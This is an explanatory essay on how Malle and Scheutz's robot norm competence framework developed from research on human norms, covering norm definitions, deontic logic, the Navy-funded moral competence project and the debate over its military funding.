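# How the robot norm competence framework grew out of research on human norms

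## What norms are and what norm competence means

Norm competence is the ability to represent, learn, reason about, act on and communicate about the norms of a community. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, have worked on the idea with colleagues since the mid-2010s as a design target for robots that operate among people. They first ask how people hold and use norms, and then what a machine would need in order to do the same.

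*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) illustrates human norm competence with the example of a phone that rings in a library. Its owner answers, whispers "hold on", leaves the building and takes the call outside in a normal voice. The situation has somehow brought several norms to the owner's mind: people should answer when someone calls them, should not talk on the phone in a library, and may whisper there briefly.

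All five parts of norm competence have a role in this small scene. The owner must have the norms stored in some form (representation), having picked them up earlier, perhaps from a sign or from the glares of other readers (learning). Two of the norms conflict once the phone rings, so the owner has to work out that a whisper and a short walk will satisfy both (reasoning). The owner then has to lower their voice and get to the door before the caller gives up (action). Communication would be needed if a librarian looked up and the owner had to apologise or explain. This list of five condenses several earlier ones, including the "norm capacity" that *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) set out to analyse and the five elements of a wider "moral competence" that *Learning How to Behave* (Malle and Scheutz) describes.

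### The working definition

The definition of a norm that underlies this work comes from Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*. They define a norm as an instruction to perform or not to perform an action A in a context C, provided that enough members of the community (i) in fact follow the instruction and enough of them (ii) demand of each other that they follow it. They call the first condition prevalence and the second normative demand. "Action" here includes mental acts, omissions and bringing about some outcome. They don't specify how many people are "enough".

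The two conditions come from a distinction in social psychology. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) separated descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what most people approve or disapprove of). The two usually agree, which makes them easy to confuse, but they motivate people differently. Descriptive norms motivate people because something everyone is doing is probably sensible, whereas injunctive norms motivate them through the prospect of other people's approval or disapproval.

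Cialdini and colleagues ran their first experiment in a hospital parking garage, where 139 visitors returned to their cars to find a large handbill under the windscreen wiper. The researchers had either strewn the floor with litter or cleaned it. Americans widely disapprove of littering, so the injunctive norm was the same for everybody, and only the evidence of what people do in that garage varied. In the dirty garage 41% of visitors dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. Some visitors had just seen a stranger, who was working with the researchers, throw down a handbill. The gap was much wider among them (54% against 6%) than among visitors whom the stranger had simply walked past (32% against 14%). The researchers concluded that the stranger's act drew attention to the floor, and so to what most people had done there.

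The evidence is weaker for the more surprising part of that result, that seeing someone litter makes people litter less in a clean place. The drop from 14% to 6% was not statistically significant by itself, and neither was a drop from 18% to 10% in a second study, when a single handbill lay on an otherwise clean path in an amusement park. According to *Social Norms*, a chapter from the open-science teaching group FORRT, a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues again found that the state of the place affects littering, but even one piece of litter could lead people to break the norm. The definition needs only the better-supported finding that the state of the place matters, which shows that what people do can sway behaviour while what they approve of stays fixed, so the two are separate. Malle and colleagues differ from Cialdini in what they call a norm. Cialdini counts both what people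 do and what they approve of as norms, but under the 2019 definition littering in a dirty garage is not a norm, because nobody demands it.

### Bicchieri's expectations

The other main ancestor is the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account opens her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society* in a chapter titled *The Rules We Live By*. Take a behavioural rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. The situations Bicchieri has in mind are "mixed-motive games", in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P knows that the rule exists and applies in S, and prefers to conform to it on condition that

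- enough other people conform (the empirical expectation), and
- enough other people expect one to conform, and may be ready to back this with sanctions (the normative expectation).

Both cases depend on what the person believes about the others. The word "may" allows for the fact that some people conform only when a sanction is possible, while for others the expectation is enough.

Because the preference is conditional, following a norm differs from being kind. Bicchieri shows this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. A benevolent player and a norm follower both like mutual cooperation best and mutual defection second. If only one player cooperates, the benevolent player would rather be the cooperator, while the norm follower may well prefer to be the defector, because the reason to follow the norm disappears when the other player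 isn't following it.

Prevalence roughly corresponds to the empirical expectation, and normative demand to the normative one. However, Bicchieri's conditions concern what people believe about each other, while those of Malle and colleagues concern what people actually do and demand. One of Bicchieri's cases shows the difference. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, who were starving hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt, and hunted alone so as not to have to share. Bicchieri holds that a norm of reciprocity plainly exists here and explains the behaviour, though an observer might never see anyone follow it. The case is harder to fit under a definition that requires people to follow the norm.

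Her other case is a community in which most women dislike wearing a veil and do not think that anyone ought to, yet each wears it because she believes the others expect it of her. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Malle and colleagues do not settle whether a demand that everybody believes exists, but few people make, is still a demand, although they note that people can be wrong about how common a norm is. The answer would matter to a robot's designer, because a robot would find a strong norm if it watched the street but none if it polled these women in private.

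### Preferences, habits, goals and values

Malle and colleagues count taking milk in coffee as a widespread preference and not as a norm, because coffee drinkers don't insist that others take it too. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm because people expect it of one another. Normative demand alone distinguishes these two examples, and Malle and colleagues also use it to distinguish norms from goals and collective habits.

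Bicchieri's comparable example is brushing her teeth in the morning, which she would do whatever anyone else did. By contrast, she would not even ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. Her test is whether a person would continue if others stopped, while the 2019 test is whether others would mind if the person stopped. The two tests give the same answer in most everyday cases.

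Values such as fairness, freedom and dignity are broader than norms. They bear on many possible actions across many situations, while a norm is an instruction for a particular kind of context. The library's phone norm may well be based on consideration for other readers, but nobody could work out from consideration alone that a two-word whisper is acceptable and a two-minute one is not.

Some evidence suggests that people distinguish norms from desires when asked about them. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) summarises a study in which people looked at pictures of everyday scenes and listed either what they were supposed to do there or what they would want to do. The two sets of answers overlapped but were clearly distinguishable. The paper gives no figure for the overlap, so this support is modest.

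### The dispute over sanctions

Many social scientists would say the definition is missing punishment. Bendor and Swistak (2001), in *The Evolution of Norms*, follow an older sociological tradition and treat norms as behavioural rules backed by sanctions. They argue that a rule is completely discretionary if breaking it is never punished. They reserve the term "social norm" for rules that also oblige third parties to punish, so that A must punish B for what B did to C. Using evolutionary game theory, which models how successful strategies spread through a population, they prove that strategies without third-party punishment cannot keep behaviour stable in any nontrivial game.

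The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) lists the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the sociologist James Coleman among those who define norms through sanctions. Its companion entry, *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), describes norms as typically appearing in regularities that sanctions and social pressure maintain.

Malle and colleagues reject the view, for which they cite Bendor and Swistak, that a norm must be upheld by sanctions. They argue that one can easily imagine a community in which some norm has never needed a sanction, and it would still be a norm. The encyclopedia's entry on social norms adds stronger objections. People often conform when they are anonymous and have almost no chance of getting caught. Punishing is also a burden on the punisher, so a theory that rests norms on punishment needs a further norm requiring people to punish,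 and then another to uphold that one. And if people followed norms only because they feared a penalty, nothing would distinguish norms from other rules that people obey because of the penalty, whatever their neighbours do.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Bendor and Swistak ask why norms persist in a population, while Malle and colleagues ask what a person has in mind when following one. Most norms could need sanctions to survive even if sanctions are not part of what a norm is. Leaving sanctions out of the definition also suits robotics, since a robot has no obvious reason to fear gossip, though Malle and colleagues do not give this as a reason.

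Still, sanctions are hard to leave out of a definition of norms altogether. If nobody would react when others ignored a demand, the demand would be hard to tell from a wish. The 2019 paper itself lists the intensity of sanctions as one kind of evidence an artificial agent should use to estimate how strong a norm is. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Geoffrey Brennan and his co-authors take a position in between, that norms make people accountable to each other, so praise and blame are appropriate whether or not anyone expresses them.

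### Three types of norm, and deontic logic

Norms come in at least three types. A prescription concerns what one should do (answer when someone calls you), a prohibition what one must not do (talk on the phone in the library), and a permission what one may do (whisper briefly). Permissions fit the working definition awkwardly because they don't instruct anyone to do anything. Perhaps for that reason, the 2021 paper lists only "two major types", prescriptions and prohibitions, and notes that whatever a norm prescribes it must also permit. But a permission can still mark an exception to a prohibition, as the permission to whisper does.

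Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with "must", "must not" and "may". Ordinary logic handles statements that are true or false, such as "X is in the library". Deontic logic adds operators that attach to an action or state and mark its standing: O for obligatory, F for forbidden and P for permissible. They are connected, so that to forbid an action is the same as to oblige people not to do it. Sarathy and colleagues write norms in this notation, with the context on the left and the marked action on the right:

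in(library, X) ⟹ F action(X, yelling)

The formula means that if X is in a library, X is forbidden to yell. This form is attractive for robotics because a program can check whether the left side holds and then look up what the right side forbids.

Sarathy and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is disputed whether this is the correct logic for norms. They add that their method does not depend on it, because "forbidden" could be an ordinary predicate instead. One difficulty is the arrow, because in classical logic an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. "If X is in a library, X must yell" would therefore be true of everybody who is somewhere else. Another difficulty is norms for people who have already broken a norm, such as "don't take calls in here, but if you do, keep your voice down". The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that simple deontic systems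 handle these badly. Malle and colleagues therefore suggest dropping the arrow and letting the operator relate an action directly to a context, written D(A, C), where D stands for any of the three types.

### Having a norm, complying with it and matching it

The definition covers when a community has a norm, and Malle and colleagues need two further concepts for individuals. A person has a *norm representation* if they know that conditions (i) and (ii) hold, meaning that people here follow the instruction and demand it of each other. A person shows *norm compliance* if they know this and try to follow the instruction because they know it. A student who knows the library's rule but takes the call at full volume has the representation and does not comply. A reader who is silent only because they have lost their voice is not complying either, since the norm is not their reason for staying silent.

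The word "because" makes this a strict standard. If the definition is read literally, a person who would not steal even if everybody else did and nobody objected is not complying with the norm against theft. Bicchieri can accept this result because she separates social norms, where conformity depends on expectations about others, from moral rules, where it need not. The result is more of a problem for Malle and his colleagues, who want one definition to cover both social and moral norms.

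For the same reason, they do not credit a machine with norm competence merely for behaving well. Several machine learning methods can train an agent to act as the people around it act, or to avoid what people punish. In their view, most such agents learn only that some action is best in a given context. It might be best because of a norm, but it might equally be best because of a desire, a habit or physical convenience. Walking upright, for example, is not a norm. An agent of this kind cannot say what it has learned. It also cannot recognise that two norms conflict, because it does not store norms as norms. In the library, it might whisper and walk outside exactly as people do, but it could not tell a librarian why.

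Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, complicate this picture because they can state rules fluently. *NormGym* (2026) tests the "normative competence" of agents built on these models by placing them in communities whose norms they do not know. The agents learned from their own violations but failed to learn from what other agents did, whether those agents broke the norms or followed them. This is a telling weakness under the 2019 definition, because an agent that understood a norm as something a whole community follows and demands should be able to learn from another agent's mistake.

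Not everyone agrees that norms have to be stored as rules in individual minds. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, defines normativity by behaviour, namely compliance, enforcement and commentary. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, go further and suggest that some norms may not be represented in any individual mind and emerge from repeated patterns of interaction. The encyclopedia's entry on normative cognition describes a proposal by the philosopher Matteo Colombo that the brain's systems for learning from reward store norms implicitly, as maps of what different environments reward. If Colombo is right, some of the trained agents that Malle and colleagues exclude might hold norms that they could act on but not state.

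## The Navy-funded project and the people who joined it

Norm competence began as part of a larger project, "Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots", which the US Office of Naval Research began to fund in 2014. The money came through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a Defense Department programme that funds basic research by university teams from several disciplines. Scheutz led the project from Tufts. His co-leaders were Malle at Brown and Selmer Bringsjord, who headed the cognitive science department at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

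### What the three partners brought

Malle had spent about twenty years studying how people make sense of each other's behaviour. Brown University lists intentionality, explanations of behaviour and blame among his topics. His 2004 book *How the Mind Explains Behavior* argues that people explain intentional acts by the person's reasons (she left early because she wanted to catch a train) and unintentional ones by causes (he dozed off because the room was warm).

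With Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe, Malle then developed a theory of blame. Someone who notices a bad event asks whether a person caused it and whether they did so intentionally. Blame then depends on the person's reasons if the act was intentional, and on whether they could and should have prevented the event if it wasn't. The theory suits programming because each answer determines what to find out next. In May 2014 Malle told Stacey, who interviewed him for Brown, that his group was beginning to formalise the theory for computers. The group was also searching thesauruses, lists of basic English, and everyday conversation for the words people use to talk about right and wrong.

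Scheutz brought DIARC, a working software architecture that connects a robot's perception, language, planning and movement. He also had experience testing robots with people, and his laboratory had run experiments on how people react when a robot protests or shows distress.

DIARC had no moral component at first. In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, a 2014 conference paper, Scheutz and Malle explain that they started with the part that carries out action scripts, which are sequences of steps towards a goal. They gave it a list of impermissible actions, which the robot checks before each step. If the action is on the list, the robot looks for a permissible alternative or a whole new plan. If it finds neither, it uses its moral reasoning component, if it has one, to determine whether refusing would be worse than going ahead. The script fails unless that component recommends going ahead.

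Scheutz and Malle also wanted to let people forbid states, not only actions, since it is easier to tell a care robot to keep a patient hydrated than to list everything that might leave the patient thirsty. But the robot then has to work out whether its goal implies a forbidden state. That reasoning might never end, and they had no settled way to limit it. A larger gap in the design was that the robot received its list from outside and could not discover for itself which actions a community forbids.

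Bringsjord specialised in logic. His group writes what a robot knows, believes and ought to do as formulas, and a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then derives what the robot should do. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) describes his plan for a two-stage ethical check. Every decision would first go through a very fast test in a simple logic. If the test found a problem, the robot would reason more slowly in richer logics designed for the purpose. Bringsjord's colleague Mei Si, who models emotions on computers, was helping to express feelings such as vengefulness in the same formal language.

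Tufts and Rensselaer announced the project in releases that share most of their text but explain the difficulty of Bringsjord's task differently. Tufts University's *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014) attributes it to scientists not yet having established what morality is in humans. The Rensselaer release attributes it to nobody yet having put *correct* moral reasoning into mathematical form. Because people's moral judgments are often inconsistent, a robot that reasoned correctly would sometimes act differently from one that reasoned like a person. Norm competence follows the human standard, which is the one Malle used.

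### What the Navy asked for

The Office of Naval Research listed "Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition" as Topic 23 in its call for proposals for fiscal year 2013, *Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative*. The Navy wanted robots and other systems to make commonsense moral judgments and explain them, especially where formal rules such as the rules of warfare do not settle what to do. It required a demonstration and suggested damage control aboard a ship or evacuating casualties from the front line.

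In the call, the Navy also expressed "intense interest" in whether people would trust a system more if it reproduced some of the variation in human moral judgment and explained itself in everyday terms. The alternatives were a strict utilitarian calculation, which picks the action with the best total consequences, and a strict set of permissions, obligations and prohibitions. The Navy's interest in human moral psychology as a possible way to build trust helps to explain why a psychologist who studied blame had such a large part in a robotics project.

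Paul Bello, a cognitive scientist at the Office of Naval Research, was the official in charge of the topic. He presented his reasons at a European conference in October 2013. *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere* (2013), a summary by EUCog, the research network that held the conference, reports Bello's view that earlier work had produced only "point solutions", such as formal versions of the rules of engagement, and that none of them had anything like general moral competence. It adds that he wanted a model of blame so that machines could understand what others think of their choices.

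Bello's slides also present the research as a direct response to Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, but the call for topic 23 came before the directive. The first outlines were due on 9 October 2012, and the department issued the directive that November. Bello may have known that the directive was coming, and it may have strengthened the case for the research.

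Bello was a researcher as well as an administrator. In 2006 he wrote a paper with Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas on robots that would take an action only if they could prove it permissible. He then headed the Navy's topic, served as programme officer for the award, and wrote more papers with Bringsjord's group in 2015. In 2019 he co-wrote, with Malle and Scheutz, the paper that supplies the working definition of a norm.

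One of the project's three leaders had therefore already published with the official who oversaw its funding. The Department of Defense (2013) said that year's awards went through merit review by a panel of experts, and nothing suggests that the choice was improper. But Bello helped shape both the request and some of the answers, so the Navy's support was not an independent endorsement of the framework and is weaker evidence for it.

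### The money and the grants

The usual figure for the award is $7.5 million over five years. It comes from Tucker's *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* (2014), a report for the news site Defense One, and Smithsonian Magazine gave the same figure that month. The university releases give no sum. The best support for the figure is the Navy's call, which capped topic 23 at $1.5 million a year for five years, or $7.5 million in total. It is less certain that the Navy paid the full amount, since the call offered three years of funding with an option for two more.

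The match also suggests that the project was a response to topic 23. So does the project's absence from the list of winners in the Department of Defense's *DOD to Award $167 Million in Research Funding* (2014), which covers the following year's competition. The link is an inference, but a strong one because Bello was in charge of both the topic and the award.

Tucker lists five universities as recipients: Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer, Georgetown and Yale. The last two had smaller roles. According to Rensselaer, Georgetown supplied one consultant, the legal scholar John Mikhail, and Yale supplied another, the experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe.

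The grant numbers help to date the ideas. Scheutz and Malle identify N00014-14-1-0144 as the MURI grant. *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014), which sets out the first version of the framework, acknowledges a different Navy grant, N00014-13-1-0269. The "13" is the fiscal year, so the Navy made this grant by the end of September 2013, more than seven months before the universities announced the MURI project.

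At least part of the framework therefore probably predates the MURI award. Bello's slides from October 2013 also support this, because they already included a diagram of blame from Malle and a list of the "constituents" of moral cognition that overlaps with the framework. If the team did answer topic 23, it also had to submit a full proposal by December 2012, which would have required some account of moral competence. However, a paper's funding acknowledgement doesn't show when the idea for it arose.

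Later papers on norms credit both the MURI grant and N00014-16-1-2278, a Navy award from fiscal 2016. By 2020 the acknowledgements also include the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for advanced research. The framework began with Navy funding, but the later work had several sponsors.

### What the project promised

The plan had four stages. The team would identify the elements of human moral competence, which Scheutz described roughly as the ability to learn, reason with, act on, and talk about laws and conventions. It would then build formal models of moral reasoning, implement them in DIARC, and test the resulting robots with people. Malle told Stacey that the tests would ask whether people trusted the robot's judgments, found its explanations convincing, and would leave a loved one in its care.

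The most ambitious item was what Tufts University, on the project's website, calls an "unprecedented hierarchy" of reasoning systems:

- The lowest and fastest level would only flag situations that raise an ethical question. Its inspiration was UIMA, the text-analysis software behind Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*
- The next level would combine deduction with analogy.
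- The remaining levels would be slower and use more expressive logics, with operators for things such as belief and obligation.

Language software would connect the hierarchy to people by turning English commands and questions into formulas, and the robot's proofs into arguments a person could follow. The team promised to release much of this as open source. The project would end with "rigorous, demanding demonstrations" of robots acting ethically while conditions changed and goals conflicted.

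### The dispute over military funding

The announcement came in the same week as a United Nations debate about autonomous weapons. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a long-standing critic of armed drones who spoke at the debate, gave Tucker two objections to the project. He first argued that it would not produce a moral robot, because morality requires an agent that understands others and knows what it is to suffer. A robot with ethical rules, he said, "won't really care" and will only follow its designer's idea of ethics.

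The researchers could accept much of this. Malle described moral competence as a set of capacities, such as knowing a community's norms and being able to justify or apologise for a violation, and he claimed only that a robot would have some of them. A robot might do these things usefully without caring about anything. Sharkey's point does count against the popular description of the project as giving robots a sense of right and wrong, a description the universities encouraged.

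Sharkey also objected to how the military might use the research. He accepted a robot that schedules help for wounded soldiers, but he found it "deeply troubling" that the military might extend such a system to weapons that decide whom to kill. Others shared the worry. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had called in 2013 for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots. Heather Roff, a scholar at the University of Denver, pointed out that the Defense Department could change its own policy on such weapons without going to Congress or even to the Secretary of Defense.

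In his slides, Bello answered that the military had no foreseeable plan to remove humans from decisions about lethal force. He wanted attention to move from targeting to disaster relief, search and rescue, and medical robots. He thought machines were already entering situations that raised moral questions, so the useful question was how to limit the harm they might do. He told Tucker that even an unarmed robot might have to choose whom to evacuate first. But he also said that the Navy could not take robots in combat zones "completely off the table", and he had cited a weapons directive to justify the research. His answer shows that the project had peaceful uses, which Sharkey had not denied, but it gives no assurance about the uses that worried Sharkey.

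Malle argued that a robot that looked after someone's ailing mother with no idea of politeness, respect or autonomy would be worse than one that had some, so "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical". The argument is persuasive if such robots are coming anyway. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks people should not give robots these jobs at all, and it does not cover weapons.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who was not part of the team, offered a bolder defence. He believed robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers, partly because they would follow the rules of engagement to the letter. That reason fits badly with the project's own thinking. Bringsjord argued that no finite set of rules could cover every situation "in the world of war" (the Tufts release omits those five words), and the Navy had asked for research on what to do when the rules don't cover a situation.

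The published work includes research on lethal decisions, notably *AI in the Sky* by Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Scheutz, which examines how people judge humans and machines that must decide whether to launch a strike. The critics were therefore right that the project's research covered military killing, although the record does not show the team building a system to do it.

### What appeared

The project's website lists dozens of publications up to 2019. The list is an imperfect guide to what the award paid for, because some of the papers date from 2011 and 2012 and others are about topics such as turn-taking in conversation.

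The research on norms is the easiest to find. It includes the 2015 paper on networks of norms, the 2017 paper with the library example, and several papers by Daniel Kasenberg and Scheutz on robots whose norms conflict. The promised experiments on human reactions to robots also appeared, and one on whether people apply different moral norms to robots won a best paper award at the main human-robot interaction conference in 2015. Other papers cover how a robot can refuse an order appropriately and avoid sounding as if it blames someone. There is less of the promised "robust treatment" of emotion, and the clearest example is a 2015 model of how empathy might shape moral judgments.

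Bringsjord's RAIR Lab at Rensselaer kept part of the open-source promise. It offers two theorem provers, a program that translates a restricted form of English into logic, and a two-dimensional simulated world for testing artificial agents. In one demonstration there, a robot that must give health packs to injured soldiers finds two soldiers and only one pack. A crude ethical robot might freeze and help neither. The lab's robot recognises the dilemma and looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack, and makes itself choose if it finds none.

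The public record supports only demonstrations of parts of the hierarchy. The lab describes a family of related logics and demonstrates several of them separately, but neither its website nor the project's describes all the levels working together inside DIARC. No title in the project's list mentions the final demonstrations either, though the team may have shown them to the Navy or on video without publishing a paper.

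The partners' work also seems to have stayed fairly separate. Bringsjord is an author of only one paper on the project's website, from 2019, while his lab lists many of its own. He was not an author of the paper on norm competence, also from 2019.

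## How the list of capacities was drawn up and revised

Malle and Scheutz described moral competence in at least four ways in May 2014, when their universities announced the project. Scheutz's version, in *Teaching robots right from wrong*, was the shortest. Its four verbs (learn, reason with, act upon and talk about) cover every part of the later idea of norm competence except representation. He may have taken representation for granted, since a robot cannot reason with a convention that it has not stored in some form.

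In the list Malle gave Stacey, a morally competent person knows the community's norms, can guide their own behaviour by them, notices and evaluates other people's violations, and has the vocabulary to justify a violation or apologise for it. This list omits learning and adds judging other people. Scheutz, a computer scientist, named operations that a program might carry out, while Malle, a psychologist, named things that other people would notice about a competent person.

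Later in the interview, Stacey asked whether the project would end with an algorithm for moral reasoning. Malle disliked the word "algorithm" because it suggested a single formula. He expected a network of processes that would integrate "perception, norm representation, learning, decision-making, and communication", and he thought it a grave mistake to look for one "moral module" in either a brain or a robot. This informal list is closer to the final five capacities than any of the formal lists from that year. It differs only in including perception and in having decision-making in place of reasoning and action.

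### From four components to five elements

Malle and Scheutz then wrote a pair of papers for an engineering ethics symposium in Chicago on 23 and 24 May. The papers have the same two authors in opposite order, and they divide moral competence differently. Malle and Scheutz proposed four components:

- a system of norms, with the language and concepts needed to communicate about them
- moral cognition and affect (the psychologists' word for emotion and feeling)
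- moral decision making and action
- moral communication

Scheutz and Malle called the norms and concepts a "moral core" and made affect a separate component, bringing the total to five. The core includes the concepts of permissible, obligatory and forbidden, an understanding of what it means to keep or break a norm, and some knowledge of the usual sanctions. They included affect partly because a robot with a model of resentment could predict how people would react to a violation and prepare a justification.

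They also asked what a human would do in the robot's place. In their example, a care robot's patient is in severe pain and asks for medication. The robot is not allowed to give any without a supervisor's permission, and it cannot reach the supervisor. A human carer's decision would probably depend on how bad the pain was, how much the carer felt for the patient, and whether the carer was willing to break a strict rule and able to defend doing so afterwards. A robot modelled on that carer would therefore need empathy and the ability to justify its actions, as well as ethical reasoning.

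By August the list had changed again. *Moral Competence in Robots?* (Malle, 2014), a paper for a conference in Aarhus, separated moral vocabulary from the norm system. This produced the best-known version of the framework, which has five elements: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral cognition and affect, moral decision making and action, and moral communication. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) kept these five and tentatively arranged them in layers, with the prerequisites at the bottom.

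Malle (2016), in *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality*, includes vocabulary as one of the prerequisites because adults need words to represent, learn, teach and deliberate about norms, and to blame, excuse and forgive. He divides this vocabulary into words for norms ("fair", "prohibited"), violations ("reckless", "thief") and responses to violations ("reprimand", "forgiveness").

Listing vocabulary as a separate capacity let the team study it separately. John Voiklis and colleagues, for example, had 300 people rate 28 verbs of moral criticism. Each person rated the verbs on one of 12 properties, such as how intense the critic's emotion was. The two dimensions underlying the ratings were how intense the criticism is and whether the critic addresses the offender. Malle suggested that a robot could begin with a few typical verbs from each corner of this two-dimensional space.

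The case for vocabulary as the foundation of everything else is weaker. Malle notes that some basic moral capacities, such as recognising typical helpful and harmful behaviour, may work without language. In *Robot Morality*, a critique of Malle's framework, Schmiljun (2017) argues that because binary code is more precise, storing millions of words with all their connotations makes sense for a robot only if it has to communicate as humans do. Malle and Scheutz later moved towards the same position.

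### Starting from what people expect of one another

Earlier writers on machine morality had often asked whether a robot could be a moral agent. They proposed criteria such as embodiment, consciousness, a soul or free will, but Malle thought many of these raised more questions than they answered. He also did not want to start from an ethical theory, because he would first have had to choose one or explain what "right" and "good" mean.

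Malle and Scheutz proposed to list the capacities that ordinary people expect of one another, assuming that people will expect at least some of these from a social robot. Engineers would then try to build some of them, and experiments would show whether people accepted the result. Malle called the list an "orienting framework" rather than a set of fixed conditions. A robot could have some of the capacities without the others, or have one to a limited degree, as children do.

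Some sceptics argue that a robot cannot make moral choices because it lacks a will that is free from prior causes. Malle and Scheutz answer that by free will most ordinary people seem to mean only the capacity to choose and act intentionally without too many constraints. In experiments, people also readily blamed robots that violated norms. Whether a robot's will is free from prior causes then matters less than whether the robot can take the blame into account the next time it chooses.

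They treat caring in the same way, which partly answers Sharkey's complaint that a robot would not really care. They suggest finding out which behaviours people treat as signs of caring, such as attending to someone, giving them priority and helping them. Sharkey could reply that signs of caring are not the same as caring. Malle accepts that the behaviour should not be a pretence, and says that working out what caring would mean for a machine is a serious challenge.

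The method is less direct than its description suggests, because Malle did not ask a sample of people what they expect of each other. He started with moral decision making, which philosophers from Aristotle onwards had treated as central to morality. He added moral cognition because psychologists had studied judgments of wrongness and blame, and moral communication because psychologists and sociologists had studied excuses, apologies and forgiveness. He then added norms and vocabulary because the other three depend on them. The list is therefore a reasonable summary of what researchers had found worth studying, but it doesn't show whether ordinary people would draw up the same one.

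A better argument for the special place of norms starts from Malle and Scheutz's view that moral decision making is like any other decision making except that moral norms guide and constrain the choice. Malle takes a similar view of moral judgment, which he thinks builds on people's ordinary understanding of social events. Without norms, each of the other elements would be an ordinary mental capacity. Malle and Scheutz therefore predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if it has a norm system and at least one of the other four elements, none of which is individually required.

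Malle was less sure that robots need norms in the human sense. People need them partly because their own desires conflict with the interests of the community, and a designer could leave selfish desires out of a robot. He wrote in 2016 that goals could then perhaps "stand in for norms after all". This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the 2019 norm competence paper, which requires an agent to represent norms as norms and not only to behave well.

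### The move to norm competence

At a robot ethics conference in 2015, Malle and colleagues asked what one of the five elements, the system of norms, consists of. Their answer was a "norm capacity" to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. A norm is activated when a situation brings it to mind, as the library did for the owner of the ringing phone. Like Scheutz's verbs in the press release, these describe what an agent does with a norm, from learning it onward.

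Learning is the main addition. In the five elements, it had been only a property of the human norm system, which Malle and Scheutz described as constantly updated, for instance when someone moves to a new culture. Malle's 2016 article shows why learning became more important. He considered it pointless to program a full network of norms in advance, because there are too many, they depend on narrow contexts, they need adjusting whenever they conflict, and new tasks bring new ones. He imagined robots that would be "raised, not programmed". Learning would also fill the gap in the team's first design, in which DIARC received its list of forbidden actions from outside.

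Malle and Scheutz kept the wider framework. In their chapter for a German handbook of machine ethics (2019), they sorted its five elements into two groups. Norms and vocabulary are the "constituents" of moral competence, while judging, acting and communicating are its "activities". They hold that vocabulary is needed primarily for communication, a smaller role than it had in 2016. Learning is still not one of the five elements, although they argue that robots cannot acquire human norms without new learning algorithms.

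"Moral cognition and affect" became "moral judgment" in this version, for reasons already given in the 2015 paper. Malle and Scheutz found no compelling evidence that people need emotion to make moral judgments, so a robot could make them without emotion if it was sensitive to the right information (how serious the violation was, who caused it, and whether they meant to). They thought emotion might still matter when the robot expressed the judgment. If it remarked coldly that a man deserved significant blame for hitting a child in the face, it could upset the people around it, who expect some show of outrage. Malle also saw an advantage in a robot's lack of anger, because a calm, private warning might not make a police officer or teacher defensive.

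In the norm competence paper, which appeared in the same year as the handbook chapter, Malle and colleagues ask how people "represent, learn, activate, update, and deploy" norms. Reasoning is not among these verbs, but they cover it in separate requirements for resolving conflicts between norms. They give less attention to communication, mentioning communication skills at the start and later suggesting that an agent should ask people about their norms, question a goal that does not match its duties, and explain how a conflict should be resolved.

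In the five elements, a competent robot judges how much blame someone deserves and may criticise them for it, whereas in the norm competence paper, other people's disapproval is one of four kinds of evidence from which the robot can learn what the norms are. Learning norms still involves some of the psychology behind blame, because to tell a norm from a desire, the robot may have to infer what a person wants and what they gave up by acting as they did.

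No paper in this series lists exactly the five capacities of representation, learning, reasoning, action and communication. The simplest way to reach them is to put "represent" before Scheutz's four verbs from 2014. Scheutz came close in 2017, when he called for robots that can "represent, learn and reason with norms and values" (quoted in Schmiljun, 2019, *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*).

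The table sorts the lists under the five capacities. The fit is loose, partly because "decision making" involves both reasoning and action. The last column holds items that don't clearly belong under any of the five.

| List | Representation | Learning | Reasoning | Action | Communication | Outside the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheutz's statement, May 2014 | – | learn | reason with | act upon | talk about | – |
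| Malle's interview list, May 2014 | knowledge of norms | – | – | guiding one's behaviour | vocabulary to justify and apologise | evaluating others' violations |
| Four components, May 2014 | norm system with its language and concepts | – | decision making | action | moral communication | moral cognition (with blame), affect |
| "Moral core" list, May 2014 | moral core | – | moral reasoning, problem solving | planning and decision making | moral communication | judgments of blame, affect |
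| Five elements, 2014–2016 | system of norms | part of the norm system | decision making | action | moral communication | vocabulary, moral cognition (with blame), affect |
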